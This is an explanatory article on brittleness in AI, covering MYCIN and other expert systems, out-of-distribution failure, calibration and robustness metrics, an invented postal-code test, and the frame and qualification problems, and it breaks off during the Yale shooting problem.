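# Brittleness in AI: Knowledge Cliffs, Graceful Degradation and Out-of-Distribution Failure

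## What does it mean to call an AI system brittle?

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence, is the tendency of a system to perform well on the cases its builders anticipated and badly on others, often with no sign that anything has gone wrong. The word comes from the study of materials, where glass is called brittle because it shatters without first bending, as copper would. AI researchers have used it since the early 1980s, first for programs made of hand-written rules and later for systems that learn from data. They have applied it to at least four failings: an abrupt limit to what a system can do, wrong answers given without warning, answers that change when something irrelevant in the input changes, and a loss of accuracy on data from a new source. A system can have one of these without the others, so whether it is brittle usually depends on which failing is meant.

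### Rules, networks and training data

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow domain such as diagnosing infections or configuring computers. *An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a survey for NASA, describes three parts: a knowledge base of facts and rules of thumb, an inference procedure that decides which rule to apply next, and a working memory that holds the current problem's data and the program's conclusions so far. A rule might read, "If the engine turns over but will not start, and the tank has fuel in it, then suspect the ignition." When the "if" side matches the working memory, the program carries out the "then" side, which changes the memory and so lets other rules apply. Builders usually gathered hundreds of such rules by interviewing specialists for weeks or months. Because the program relies entirely on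 these rules, it has no answer when none of them match, and it will apply a matching rule even to a case the rule's author never imagined.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Instead of writing rules for it, engineers train it by feeding it examples, comparing its outputs with the right answers, and repeatedly shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Doing this with many layers is called deep learning. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next; further training turns it into a chatbot or an agent that carries out tasks. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, treats language models as one more way of capturing knowledge. Expert systems contained rules that specialists dictated and people could read, whereas a language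 model takes its knowledge from uncurated internet text and stores it in weights that people can hardly inspect.

Training examples are a sample from a larger population, and that population's particular mix of inputs and answers is the training distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) writes this distribution as a joint probability P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the correct answer. New data are in-distribution if they have the same P(X, Y) as the training data, and out of distribution (OOD) if they do not. The distinction matters because training minimises the average error on the sample. With enough examples, that average comes close to the average error over the population the sample came from, but this guarantee does not extend to OOD data.

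The two probabilities can differ in more than one way. Under what Tamang and colleagues call covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. If the training photographs show dogs sitting on grass and a new one shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, the right answer is still "dog". Under semantic shift, the relation itself changes or a new category appears, as when a classifier trained to choose between cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox. Neither answer is right, so the best it can do is abstain (decline to answer). Such shifts often have ordinary causes. Someone assembling a set of handwritten characters may throw out the illegible ones, although some real handwriting is illegible. A model that forecasts electricity demand from past weather and usage may stay in service while the climate changes and households install renewable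 energy.

By the strict definition, almost any new data set is out of distribution to some degree, so the practical question is how far. This is hard to judge for language models because they are trained on so much text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem with a toy case, in which a model is trained from scratch only on short stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then tested on stories with errors inserted into a chosen share of the words. Typing errors are certainly new to that model, which nobody could assume of a commercial one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, argues that broad training covers more cases but also makes a test more likely to resemble something in the training data. A model can therefore look robust and still fail when the goal, the form of the interaction or some hidden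 assumption changes.

### What people have meant by the word

Gevarter's 1982 survey noted "fragile behavior at the boundaries" of most expert systems, and added that even some of the best occasionally gave wrong answers there. John McCarthy gave the lasting definition of brittleness in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984). He called such programs brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and because "they usually don't recognize their own limitations". These are separate problems, since a program could be impossible to extend and still flag every case outside its scope. McCarthy's example, the medical program MYCIN, rejected the names of bacteria it had no entry for, but gave dangerously incomplete advice on cholera without a warning.

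McCarthy's complaint about extending a program is ambiguous. Taken literally, it is about the work of modifying the program, but most later writers have taken it to be about what the unmodified program does when a strange case arrives. Buchanan's *Expert Systems*, a 1980s overview of what such programs might do on a space station, asked for two separate kinds of flexibility. The program should give good advice about situations it has never met, and it should have room for new knowledge while people are building or modifying it. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quoted McCarthy's definition but used "brittleness" only for failure on problems the builders had not foreseen, and listed the work of adding knowledge as a separate bottleneck. That narrower use fits Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's later description of a plateau of competence that ends in a cliff.

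A more recent definition, from Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), does not mention warning. It defines a brittle component as one that works very well within some bounds and breaks readily once conditions exceed them. Both conditions must hold, so a system that is mediocre everywhere is not brittle, and neither is one that degrades slowly. Lohn doubted that deep networks met either condition, partly because their accuracy fell gradually in experiments. He doubted their performance within bounds because it compared poorly with that of certified machinery. The best image classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in a hundred uses on familiar kinds of picture, whereas a classifier handling ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the loosest hourly failure rate in aviation. But Lohn granted that the same classifiers already outperformed people at the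 task, and by that standard they did work well within bounds.

A program that fails abruptly but always signals the failure is brittle by Lohn's definition and only half brittle by McCarthy's. A program that declines gradually while still reporting high confidence is the opposite case. People who hold different definitions can argue for a long time over whether a system is brittle, and the quickest way to settle the argument is to measure each failing.

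### Four notions and how to measure them

To find a sharp competence boundary, or knowledge cliff, testers arrange cases by difficulty, or by distance from the cases for which the system has rules or training examples, and plot accuracy against that scale. A system has a knowledge cliff if its accuracy stays high and level, then falls steeply, losing a lot of accuracy for a small increase in difficulty or distance. It degrades gracefully if its accuracy declines in proportion to the increase. A scale that squeezes the middling cases together will make any gradual decline look like a cliff, so the difficulty scale needs some basis other than the results of the system under test.

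Failure without warning calls for two numbers per answer, namely how confident the system was and whether it was right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow the underlying question from aviation and nuclear engineering: can the system recognise when it is likely to fail? *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) puts it more plainly, asking whether the system is correct when it is confident. The match between stated confidence and actual accuracy is called calibration. To measure it, testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

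calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of answers in all. If a system gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence and gets sixty right, that bin has a gap of 30 points. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the total from 1, so that a higher score is better.

Well-calibrated confidence can still be useless as a warning. A system that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right has zero calibration error, but its confidence scores don't show users which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often the right answer has higher confidence across all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A perfect score is 1, and confidence that varies at random scores about 0.5.

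Sensitivity to irrelevant changes is the easiest of the four to state. An irrelevant change leaves the correct answer the same, such as rewording "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan" or returning a database's columns in another order. The tester gives the system each item before and after the change and reports the share of answers that flip. For rephrased instructions, Rabanser and colleagues use a slightly different measure, which divides accuracy on the rephrased tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. The two measures can give different results. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, and rewording turns ten of its right answers wrong and ten of its wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80% and the ratio is 1, but at least 20% of the answers have flipped. The flip rate is the better guide to whether phrasing sways the system, though the ratio may be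 enough for someone who only cares about the number of completed tasks.

Poor transfer is a drop in accuracy between the original source of data and a new one, such as between scans from the hospital that supplied the training images and scans from another hospital. It resembles sensitivity to irrelevant changes, but the comparison is less controlled. A flip test uses the same item with and without the change, so any difference in the answer must come from the change or from randomness in the system, which repeated runs can expose. Because a transfer test uses different items, some of the drop may come from the new items being harder, for people as well as machines, and the drop alone is not enough to tell how much.

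None of the four measures general ability. Rabanser and colleagues stress this about their own metrics, because a very capable system can be less reliable than a modest one working within its range.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical test with invented numbers, two programs read handwritten postal codes. A tester gives each program 500 envelopes, 100 at each of five levels of smudging, and records the share of codes it reads correctly and its average stated confidence.

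| Smudging | A: accuracy | A: confidence | B: accuracy | B: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 98% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 89% | 96% |
| 2 | 96% | 95% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 31% | 33% | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 12% | 15% | 68% | 95% |

Program A has a cliff. Its accuracy drops one point at each of the early steps and then 65 points between levels 2 and 3, but its confidence drops too and stays within 3 points of its accuracy. Program B degrades gracefully, losing 7 points of accuracy at every step, but its confidence barely moves and is 27 points too high by level 4.

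If a post office needs the machine to sort every envelope by itself, program B is clearly better, with 90 codes misread against 166 for A. The result changes if a clerk reads every envelope on which the program's confidence is below 90%. Assuming confidence hardly varies within a level, program A passes 200 envelopes to the clerk and misreads 9 of the remaining 300. Program B is always at least 95% confident, so it passes none and still misreads 90. With a clerk, program A is therefore safer despite its cliff, but it gives the clerk much more work.

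A test on clean envelopes alone would not have shown any of this, because at level 0 the programs differ by 2 points in accuracy and both are almost perfectly calibrated. The table also doesn't measure the other two failings. To test sensitivity to irrelevant changes, the tester would have to photograph the same envelopes again with, for instance, a different stamp in the corner, and count the codes that the program read differently. To test transfer, the tester would need mail from another country, where people write their ones and sevens differently. Program A might do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

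### The claim that deep learning repeats the old failure

Several researchers hold that neural networks are brittle much as expert systems were. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define brittleness as failure to produce reasonable outcomes on challenges just beyond a system's expertise. They call it a well-known shortcoming of the expert systems of the 1980s and say that it "applies equally well" to systems trained on large amounts of data. Their examples are image classifiers that misidentify objects, the gaffes of early GPT language models, and self-driving cars that make baffling mistakes. They argue that both generations of AI have expertise but no common sense to fall back on, and they define common sense as the ability to use ordinary experience to achieve practical goals. In their view, more facts or more training data would not supply it. Their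 definition also counts a system as brittle if it produces no outcome at all, so the refusals that save Program A in the post office would count against it.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, writes that deep-learning systems, "like all AI systems of the past", can make unpredictable errors in situations that differ from their training data. Mitchell attributes the brittleness of earlier rule-based systems to experts leaving out knowledge they were not aware of having, and that of neural networks to shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but don't make it right. Mitchell adds that networks can also err when an input is altered in tiny ways that are irrelevant or even invisible to a person. Mitchell wrote that it was still a matter of debate whether more layers and more data would fix any of these problems.

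Senator's paper, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, compares the expert systems boom with the current AI boom and considers how such booms might end. Expert systems attracted perhaps a billion dollars of investment in 1985, while corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024. The number of AAAI papers with language models in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Senator lists brittleness among the limitations that turned people against expert systems, whose results were unreliable at best at or beyond the boundary of their knowledge. But Senator expressly leaves aside the technical debate over what language models can and cannot do, and does not say that they are brittle in the same way.

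The claim that AI systems are brittle therefore has serious backers, but its meaning is unclear. An image classifier whose answer flips when a few pixels change is certainly failing, but that isn't evidence of the cliff people complained of in the 1980s. The systems have also changed a great deal since 2021. According to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, but their performance remained "jagged", with failures on some tasks that look simple. Jagged performance is compatible with any of the four failings but doesn't establish any of them.

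Expert systems are hard to compare with modern networks because few performance curves or error rates survive for them. Gevarter wrote in 1982 that the field still needed a methodology for validating expert systems, and much of the surviving evidence about their failures is description by the people who built or criticised them. Whether deep learning repeats their brittleness has to be answered separately for each of the four measures, and the answers may differ.

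## How did expert systems fail at the edge of their knowledge?

MYCIN is a good program for studying this question because its builders published its inner workings, test results and a long account of its faults. They developed it at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, put its knowledge at 450 rules and 500 to 1,000 individual facts, such as how a given bacterium reacts to a laboratory stain.

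### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN worked backwards from a question to the facts needed to answer it, a procedure called backward chaining. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces the start of a typical chain. Every consultation began with one "goal rule", whose first condition was that the patient had an organism requiring treatment. Since this was not yet known, MYCIN looked up the relevant rules. Under one, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. Under another, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could determine where the sample had come from, so MYCIN prompted the physician for this information, and the answer settled the earlier questions in turn. For laboratory results, MYCIN prompted the physician first and used its rules only if the physician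 did not know.

Each fact and each rule carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain). Suppose MYCIN has a factor of 1.0 for an organism being gram-negative (a result of the standard stain), 0.8 for its being rod-shaped and 0.6 for its growing in air. One rule required all of these and concluded, with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN took the weakest condition and multiplied it by the strength of the rule:

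min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.48

If another rule supported the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN added that factor in proportion to the room left below 1:

0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.688

MYCIN treated any condition with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as false, which spared the physician questions about possibilities with very weak support. If a condition's only support came from two rules that each gave it a factor of 0.1, MYCIN still treated it as false, because the combined factor was 0.19.

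MYCIN's certainty factors look like probabilities, but its builders eventually decided that they mixed the likelihood of a conclusion with the importance of acting on it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's retrospective book, describes this view. A dangerous organism could get a high factor without being very likely. It is hard to judge whether MYCIN was calibrated, because its factors were not presented as the share of conclusions that would be right.

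A full MYCIN consultation took about 50 or 60 questions. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) gives the example of a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. MYCIN identifies four candidate organisms and recommends gentamicin, which covers all four, along with a dose and a warning to change it if the kidneys fail.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

MYCIN could degrade gracefully when data were incomplete. A physician who did not know an answer could type "unknown", and MYCIN would ignore any rule that depended on that answer and try others. This often did little harm, because the builders had deliberately given it overlapping rules. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a patient whose purplish rash pointed to one form of bacterial meningitis. If the physician had overlooked the rash, MYCIN would still have recommended treatment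 for that form based on the patient's age and spinal fluid. Buchanan reports that when too many facts were missing, MYCIN warned the user that too little was known about the case for a reliable conclusion.

Yet in the same paper Buchanan listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the characteristics of expert systems at the time, and added that the programs offered little guidance on whether a new problem suited them. The other characteristics were a narrow domain, a limited language for stating facts, limiting assumptions about the problem and how to solve it, stylised input, output and explanations, little help with early design decisions, and dependence on a single expert to keep the knowledge consistent. The domains were narrow because adding knowledge was slow. Builders added about two debugged rules a week, and INTERNIST, the broadest medical program, had taken more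 than ten years to cover roughly 30% of internal medicine.

MYCIN could detect a missing fact only if the fact was on its list of clinical parameters. The 1976 version had 65 parameters, such as the site of a culture or the patient's allergies, and each rule named the ones it used. The program could therefore detect when a parameter it needed had no value, but not when a relevant circumstance had no parameter at all. Shortliffe remarked that the parameters would completely specify a patient's status only if they covered everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present".

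MYCIN compared each of the physician's answers with a list of expected ones, then tried synonyms and spelling corrections, and asked again if nothing matched. It therefore rejected newly discovered bacteria, but an unfamiliar situation described in familiar words passed the check. McCarthy once told MYCIN that a culture came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, and that the patient was male. MYCIN accepted both answers because each was valid for its own question and nothing in the program compared the two. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges this error and similar "far-out bugs" that people found simply because they knew no medicine.

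MYCIN could also give dangerous advice about a patient who had no infection. If it found no organism that needed treatment, its goal rule ended with the advice that the patient did not require therapy. A hypothetical patient with a brain haemorrhage would not need antibiotics, but leaving them without any treatment would be disastrous.

### The cholera case

In McCarthy's best-known example, a physician tells MYCIN that a patient has *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera, in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy accepted that this would presumably kill the bacteria. But cholera causes diarrhoea so severe that a patient can die from the loss of water and salts within days, sometimes hours, and the urgent treatment is to replace them. A patient given only the antibiotic would most likely die long before the two weeks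 were up.

The program could not catch this because it could not represent what was wrong. According to McCarthy, its ontology, the set of things its variables could stand for, included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. MYCIN also worked from a single snapshot of the patient, so it could not follow the course of a disease. To reject its own advice, it would have needed the information that the fluid loss kills quickly, that tetracycline does not replace fluid, and that a drug cannot help a patient who has already died. A specialist dictating rules about antibiotics would be unlikely to mention the last of these.

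Cholera was not obviously outside MYCIN's domain. Since the program accepted the name, *Vibrio cholerae* must have been on its list of organisms. That list eventually held 120 organisms, but the rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence, and the program handled the others through tables and earlier cultures. MYCIN's vocabulary was thus broader than its medical reasoning. It could match an organism on the list to an effective drug and still lack any knowledge of what else the patient needed.

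McCarthy did not predict that patients would die, because the physician "will presumably know that the diarrhea has to be treated" and would look elsewhere for how to do it. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its users had common sense and understood its limits. He suspected that the worry about doctors being misled came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots. A physician and MYCIN together could therefore do less harm and be much less brittle than MYCIN alone. But the physician had to notice the omission unaided, because MYCIN's advice on cholera came with no warning signal. In the previous section's invented post office, the clerk could use program A's low confidence to decide which envelopes to read.

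### The plateau and the cliff

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, offered a general explanation of why expert systems did so well inside their domains and so badly outside. They first defined three thresholds for how much a program knows. Below the well-formedness threshold, a program doesn't know enough even to state the problem. Above it, each added piece of knowledge helps more than the last, until the program reaches the competence threshold and performs like an ordinary practitioner. Further knowledge deals mostly with rare cases, and beyond the total expert threshold it adds very little. They estimated that many useful tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules for competence, and about as many again to get much of the way to total expertise.

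Dendral, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, showed how much specific knowledge could narrow a search. For one chemical formula, 42,867,912 structures were possible within the limits of three-dimensional space. Rules about chemical bonds, mass spectrometry and basic chemistry cut these to about a million, and rules for interpreting one more kind of measurement left a single candidate.

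Lenat and Feigenbaum also claimed that expert systems stay on a high plateau of competence until they reach the limit of their knowledge, and "then they fall off precipitously". Their graph of the thresholds is not evidence for this cliff, because it shows performance rising as builders add knowledge to a program. A graph of the cliff would need to plot the performance of one finished program on increasingly unusual cases.

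Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that people also perform worse outside their expertise, but that their competence covers a broader range and declines more gradually, because specialists also have many layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, experience of the same manufacturer's other products, or a component handbook. If those fail, the engineer can treat the circuit like plumbing and look for leaks, switch it off and on, or hit it. Their Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing analogies with distant subjects.

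An expert system has nothing comparable to fall back on. Their hypothetical example is a program for skin diseases that, given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, might diagnose measles. A program like MYCIN could make this mistake. Such a program would ask for the patient's age and whether there are spots on the body, and the user could answer both questions truthfully. No rule would require the patient to be a living thing, because the specialists took that for granted. Writing down every such condition is impossible in practice, a difficulty known as the qualification problem.

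Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that they called breadth a hypothesis rather than a principle because they did not have as much hard evidence for it as for specific knowledge. Most of their evidence came from other parts of AI. For instance, a program that reads English must know something about the size of boxes and pens to work out that "pen" in "the box is in the pen" means an enclosure. This supports the need for general knowledge, but it does not show how steeply a medical program's accuracy falls at the edge of its knowledge.

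### What the tests measured

Expert systems' performance within their area of knowledge was tested with some care. For the 1979 study by Yu and colleagues, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods or its knowledge base on meningitis chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, with at most three viral cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription.

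Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
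|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, while the five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. The judges disagreed a good deal. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, as did four judges, while the other four wanted to add a second drug. MYCIN's lead over the specialists was not statistically significant, but the study is good evidence that it performed at their level on hard meningitis cases.

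All ten patients had meningitis, though, so the study measured how well MYCIN performed within its area of knowledge, not at the edge. The team also tested the program's knowledge of meningitis on several hundred further cases, but these didn't test the edge either. The builders had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards, where the patients would have been more varied, but they never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978.

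Nobody appears to have measured the cliff. The same judges could have rated MYCIN's advice on meningitis, then on infections it partly covered, infections it did not cover, and illnesses that only resemble infections. The published evaluation contains no such series, and Lenat and Feigenbaum gave no figures for the drop they described. The claim seems to rest on examples such as the cholera patient and the male patient with amniotic fluid. One clear example is enough to show that a system can fail without warning, but these examples cannot show that the drop was steep. People would probably have repeated the same stories if MYCIN's advice had become only slightly worse just outside its domain and absurd much further out.

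Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1, later XCON, to check that orders for its computers were complete and to work out how the parts fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise*, report that it configured over 97% of orders for one family of machines, but not how it behaved on the rest. They also report that, of roughly 2,500 rules the company added to the first version, about half refined what the program already did and the other half extended it to new types of machine or new tasks, such as laying out cables. The company assigned staff to investigate problem reports and change the rules, so XCON's range kept expanding, unlike MYCIN's after 1978.

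### Were shallow rules to blame?

By the late 1980s many researchers blamed these failures on "shallow" rules, which link symptoms to conclusions without a theory of what connects them. MYCIN was a standard example. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik pointed out that it had no model of the healthy body, of how diseases cause symptoms or of how treatments work. Clancey (1981) had examined how MYCIN's rules left out the reasons behind them in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*. On this view a program needed "deep" knowledge of causes before it could cope with new problems, degrade gracefully or detect its own limits.

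Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, examined that charge and found it unproven. They did not deny the failures, but argued that the evidence linked them only to a general lack of knowledge, not to the form in which the programs stored it. They also argued that first-generation systems had already used most of the methods people called deep, and that deeper methods add to shallow ones rather than replace them.

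The cholera case gives some support to both sides. One more shallow rule, to recommend replacing fluids whenever the organism is *Vibrio cholerae*, would have corrected the advice, as Karp and Wilkins's position implies. But that rule would not help with the next disease that kills by dehydration, whereas a model of how the body loses and replaces water might cover several such diseases. The advantage of deeper knowledge would then be that each piece covers more cases. Deeper knowledge would not remove the edge, since a program with an excellent model of body fluids could still miss a danger unrelated to them.

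In the 1986 chapter *Escaping Brittleness*, John Holland, a computer scientist known for inventing genetic algorithms, also blamed such programs' inability to adapt. People had to revise them whenever the domain changed even slightly. MYCIN had this limitation. McCarthy noted that it never compared one patient's infection with another's and would have been difficult to modify to learn from experience. It would have given the next cholera patient the same advice even if the first had died.

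Holland's remedy was the classifier system, a large set of simple condition-action rules that operate in parallel. The system strengthens rules that lead to good results, and a genetic algorithm creates new rules by recombining parts of the strong ones. Unlike Lenat and Feigenbaum, who wanted to give programs vast general knowledge, Holland wanted programs to find the rules they lacked by trial and error. This requires feedback on earlier decisions, which is easy to get in a simulation but very hard to get in a hospital. Even with feedback, the system must handle the first case of a new kind with the rules it already has.

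## Why is it so hard to write rules for every case?

One extra rule would have corrected MYCIN's advice on cholera, but only after somebody had noticed that the rule was missing. It is harder to say whether a team could write all such rules in advance. John McCarthy had been working on that question for about fifteen years when he wrote about cholera, and his work had revealed two obstacles. The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. The qualification problem, which the earlier example of the car with measles illustrates, is the impossibility of listing every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. Both arose in logic-based AI, where a program stores its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and deduces from them what to do.

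### What an action leaves alone

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while trying to prove the trivial claim that a person who looks up a friend's number can then telephone the friend. The proof failed because their axioms did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after opening the telephone book.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a smaller example with two effect axioms, which state what an action changes:

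Paint(x, c) makes Colour(x, c) true
Move(x, p) makes Position(x, p) true

Suppose object A is red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The axioms imply that A is now in the garden. They do not imply that it is blue, because they leave open the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. To close the gap, the programmer has to add two frame axioms:

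Move(x, p) leaves Colour(x, c) as it was
Paint(x, c) leaves Position(x, p) as it was

In larger domains, frame axioms soon outnumber effect axioms because most actions leave most properties alone. With 20 actions and 50 properties, there are 1,000 pairs. If each action changes 2 properties, 40 pairs need an effect axiom and the other 960 need a frame axiom. A 21st action would add 2 effect axioms and 48 frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the total at roughly twice the number of pairs, since a yes-or-no property needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. Most of these axioms are obvious, such as their example that electing a new prime minister of Canada does not change an object's colour.

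A single general axiom cannot replace rules for every case. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, considers "If anything is blue, it stays blue", which is false if somebody can paint things red. People seem to assume instead that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. AI researchers call this rule of thumb the common sense law of inertia.

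Ordinary logic cannot express that rule because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. As McCarthy explained in *Circumscription* (1980), a proof from some premises is still a proof when more are added. Suppose a program has concluded by inertia that object A is still blue after the move, and someone then adds the fact that the move ended in a pot of red paint. The program should withdraw its conclusion, but ordinary logic only lets it add the conclusion that A is red, so it ends up with a contradiction.

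Some early planning programs got round this by assuming that an action changed nothing except what its definition listed. Dennett objects that nobody ever does just one thing. If he carries a plate of turkey to the table, and the definition of carrying mentions only the plate, the program still records the turkey as being in the kitchen.

### The rowboat and the missing bridge

The qualification problem concerns the conditions for an action rather than its effects. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), McCarthy tried to write down what everyone knows about boats. His simplest rule was roughly that if things get into a boat, the boat travels to another point on the shore, and the things get out, then they are at that point. He called this "too rigid to be true", since a rowboat may leak or have no oars. Even if the rule covers those cases, a critic can always think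 of another, such as McCarthy's example of a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk.

Each added condition also makes the rule harder to use. A program that must prove every condition before it sets out has to prove, among other things, that there is no hawk. Yet the added conditions may improve accuracy very little. As a made-up example, suppose a thousand different mishaps can each spoil one crossing in 100,000. A rule that ignores all of them fails on about 1% of trips, and adding exceptions for a hundred of them lowers that only to about 0.9%.

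McCarthy's best-known illustration is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. Saul Amarel, a computer scientist, had reduced each state of the puzzle to three digits for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The start is 331, the goal is 000, and a program can easily find the eleven crossings between them:

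331 → 220 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

The hard part is getting from the English text to those digits. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If the puzzler rewrites the text to exclude bridges, the same person proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the intended solution, this "inventive dunce" objects that the boat might have a leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Every objection is logically sound. Amarel's digits work only if none of these things happens, and nothing in the original puzzle rules them out.

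### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to conclusions. The program assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that its facts force to have it. If A(P) stands for the known facts about a property P, circumscribing P adds this schema:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ is any property that could replace P. The left side is the condition that Φ fits all the facts and covers nothing that P does not. The right side is the conclusion that P covers nothing beyond Φ, so the two coincide. Suppose P means "is a block", the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and Φ means "is A, B or C". Φ fits the facts, so A, B and C are the only blocks. If someone adds that D is a block, Φ no longer fits and the conclusion no longer follows, whereas in monotonic logic a new fact never invalidates an earlier conclusion.

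To solve the river puzzle, the program needs a rule that a boat can cross unless something prevents it. It then circumscribes "prevents", so if the facts do not imply a leak, a lack of oars or any other obstacle, it concludes that there is none. It can conclude in the same way that there is no bridge. If the puzzle later mentions a leak, the program drops its conclusion that there are no obstacles, without needing a new rule.

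This makes the rule usable but not safe, as McCarthy acknowledged. The conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. By convention, a puzzle mentions everything that matters, but someone beside a real river can treat the conclusion only as a conjecture. In another of his examples, a program is given three things that can prevent it from moving one block onto another: one of them is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or the block to be moved is too heavy. If someone had glued a light, uncovered block to the table, the program would conclude that nothing prevented the move.

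McCarthy also considered using probabilities, but rejected the idea because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges and sea monsters occur to them, so they have no list of possibilities to assign odds to. This is a good objection to giving each mishap its own probability, but a weaker one to making a single estimate that covers all mishaps. In the invented example above, a program could report a 1% chance of failure for every crossing and be perfectly calibrated. But the figure would be the same for a sound boat and a leaking one, so it would not help anyone decide which boat to inspect.

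### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy hoped that a good solution to the qualification problem would also solve the frame problem. The idea was to write one general axiom, that a fact persists through an event unless something is abnormal about that fact and that event, and then circumscribe "abnormal". Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a simple story with an obvious right answer. Both worked at Yale, and the story became known as the Yale shooting problem.

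Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a man. Besides the axiom about persistence, the program has three more: the man is alive at the start, a gun is loaded after someone loads it, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which counts as an abnormality in the persistence of life. No axiom links waiting to any change. The man should therefore be dead at the end, but two histories satisfy the axioms.

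| | Expected history | Rival history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
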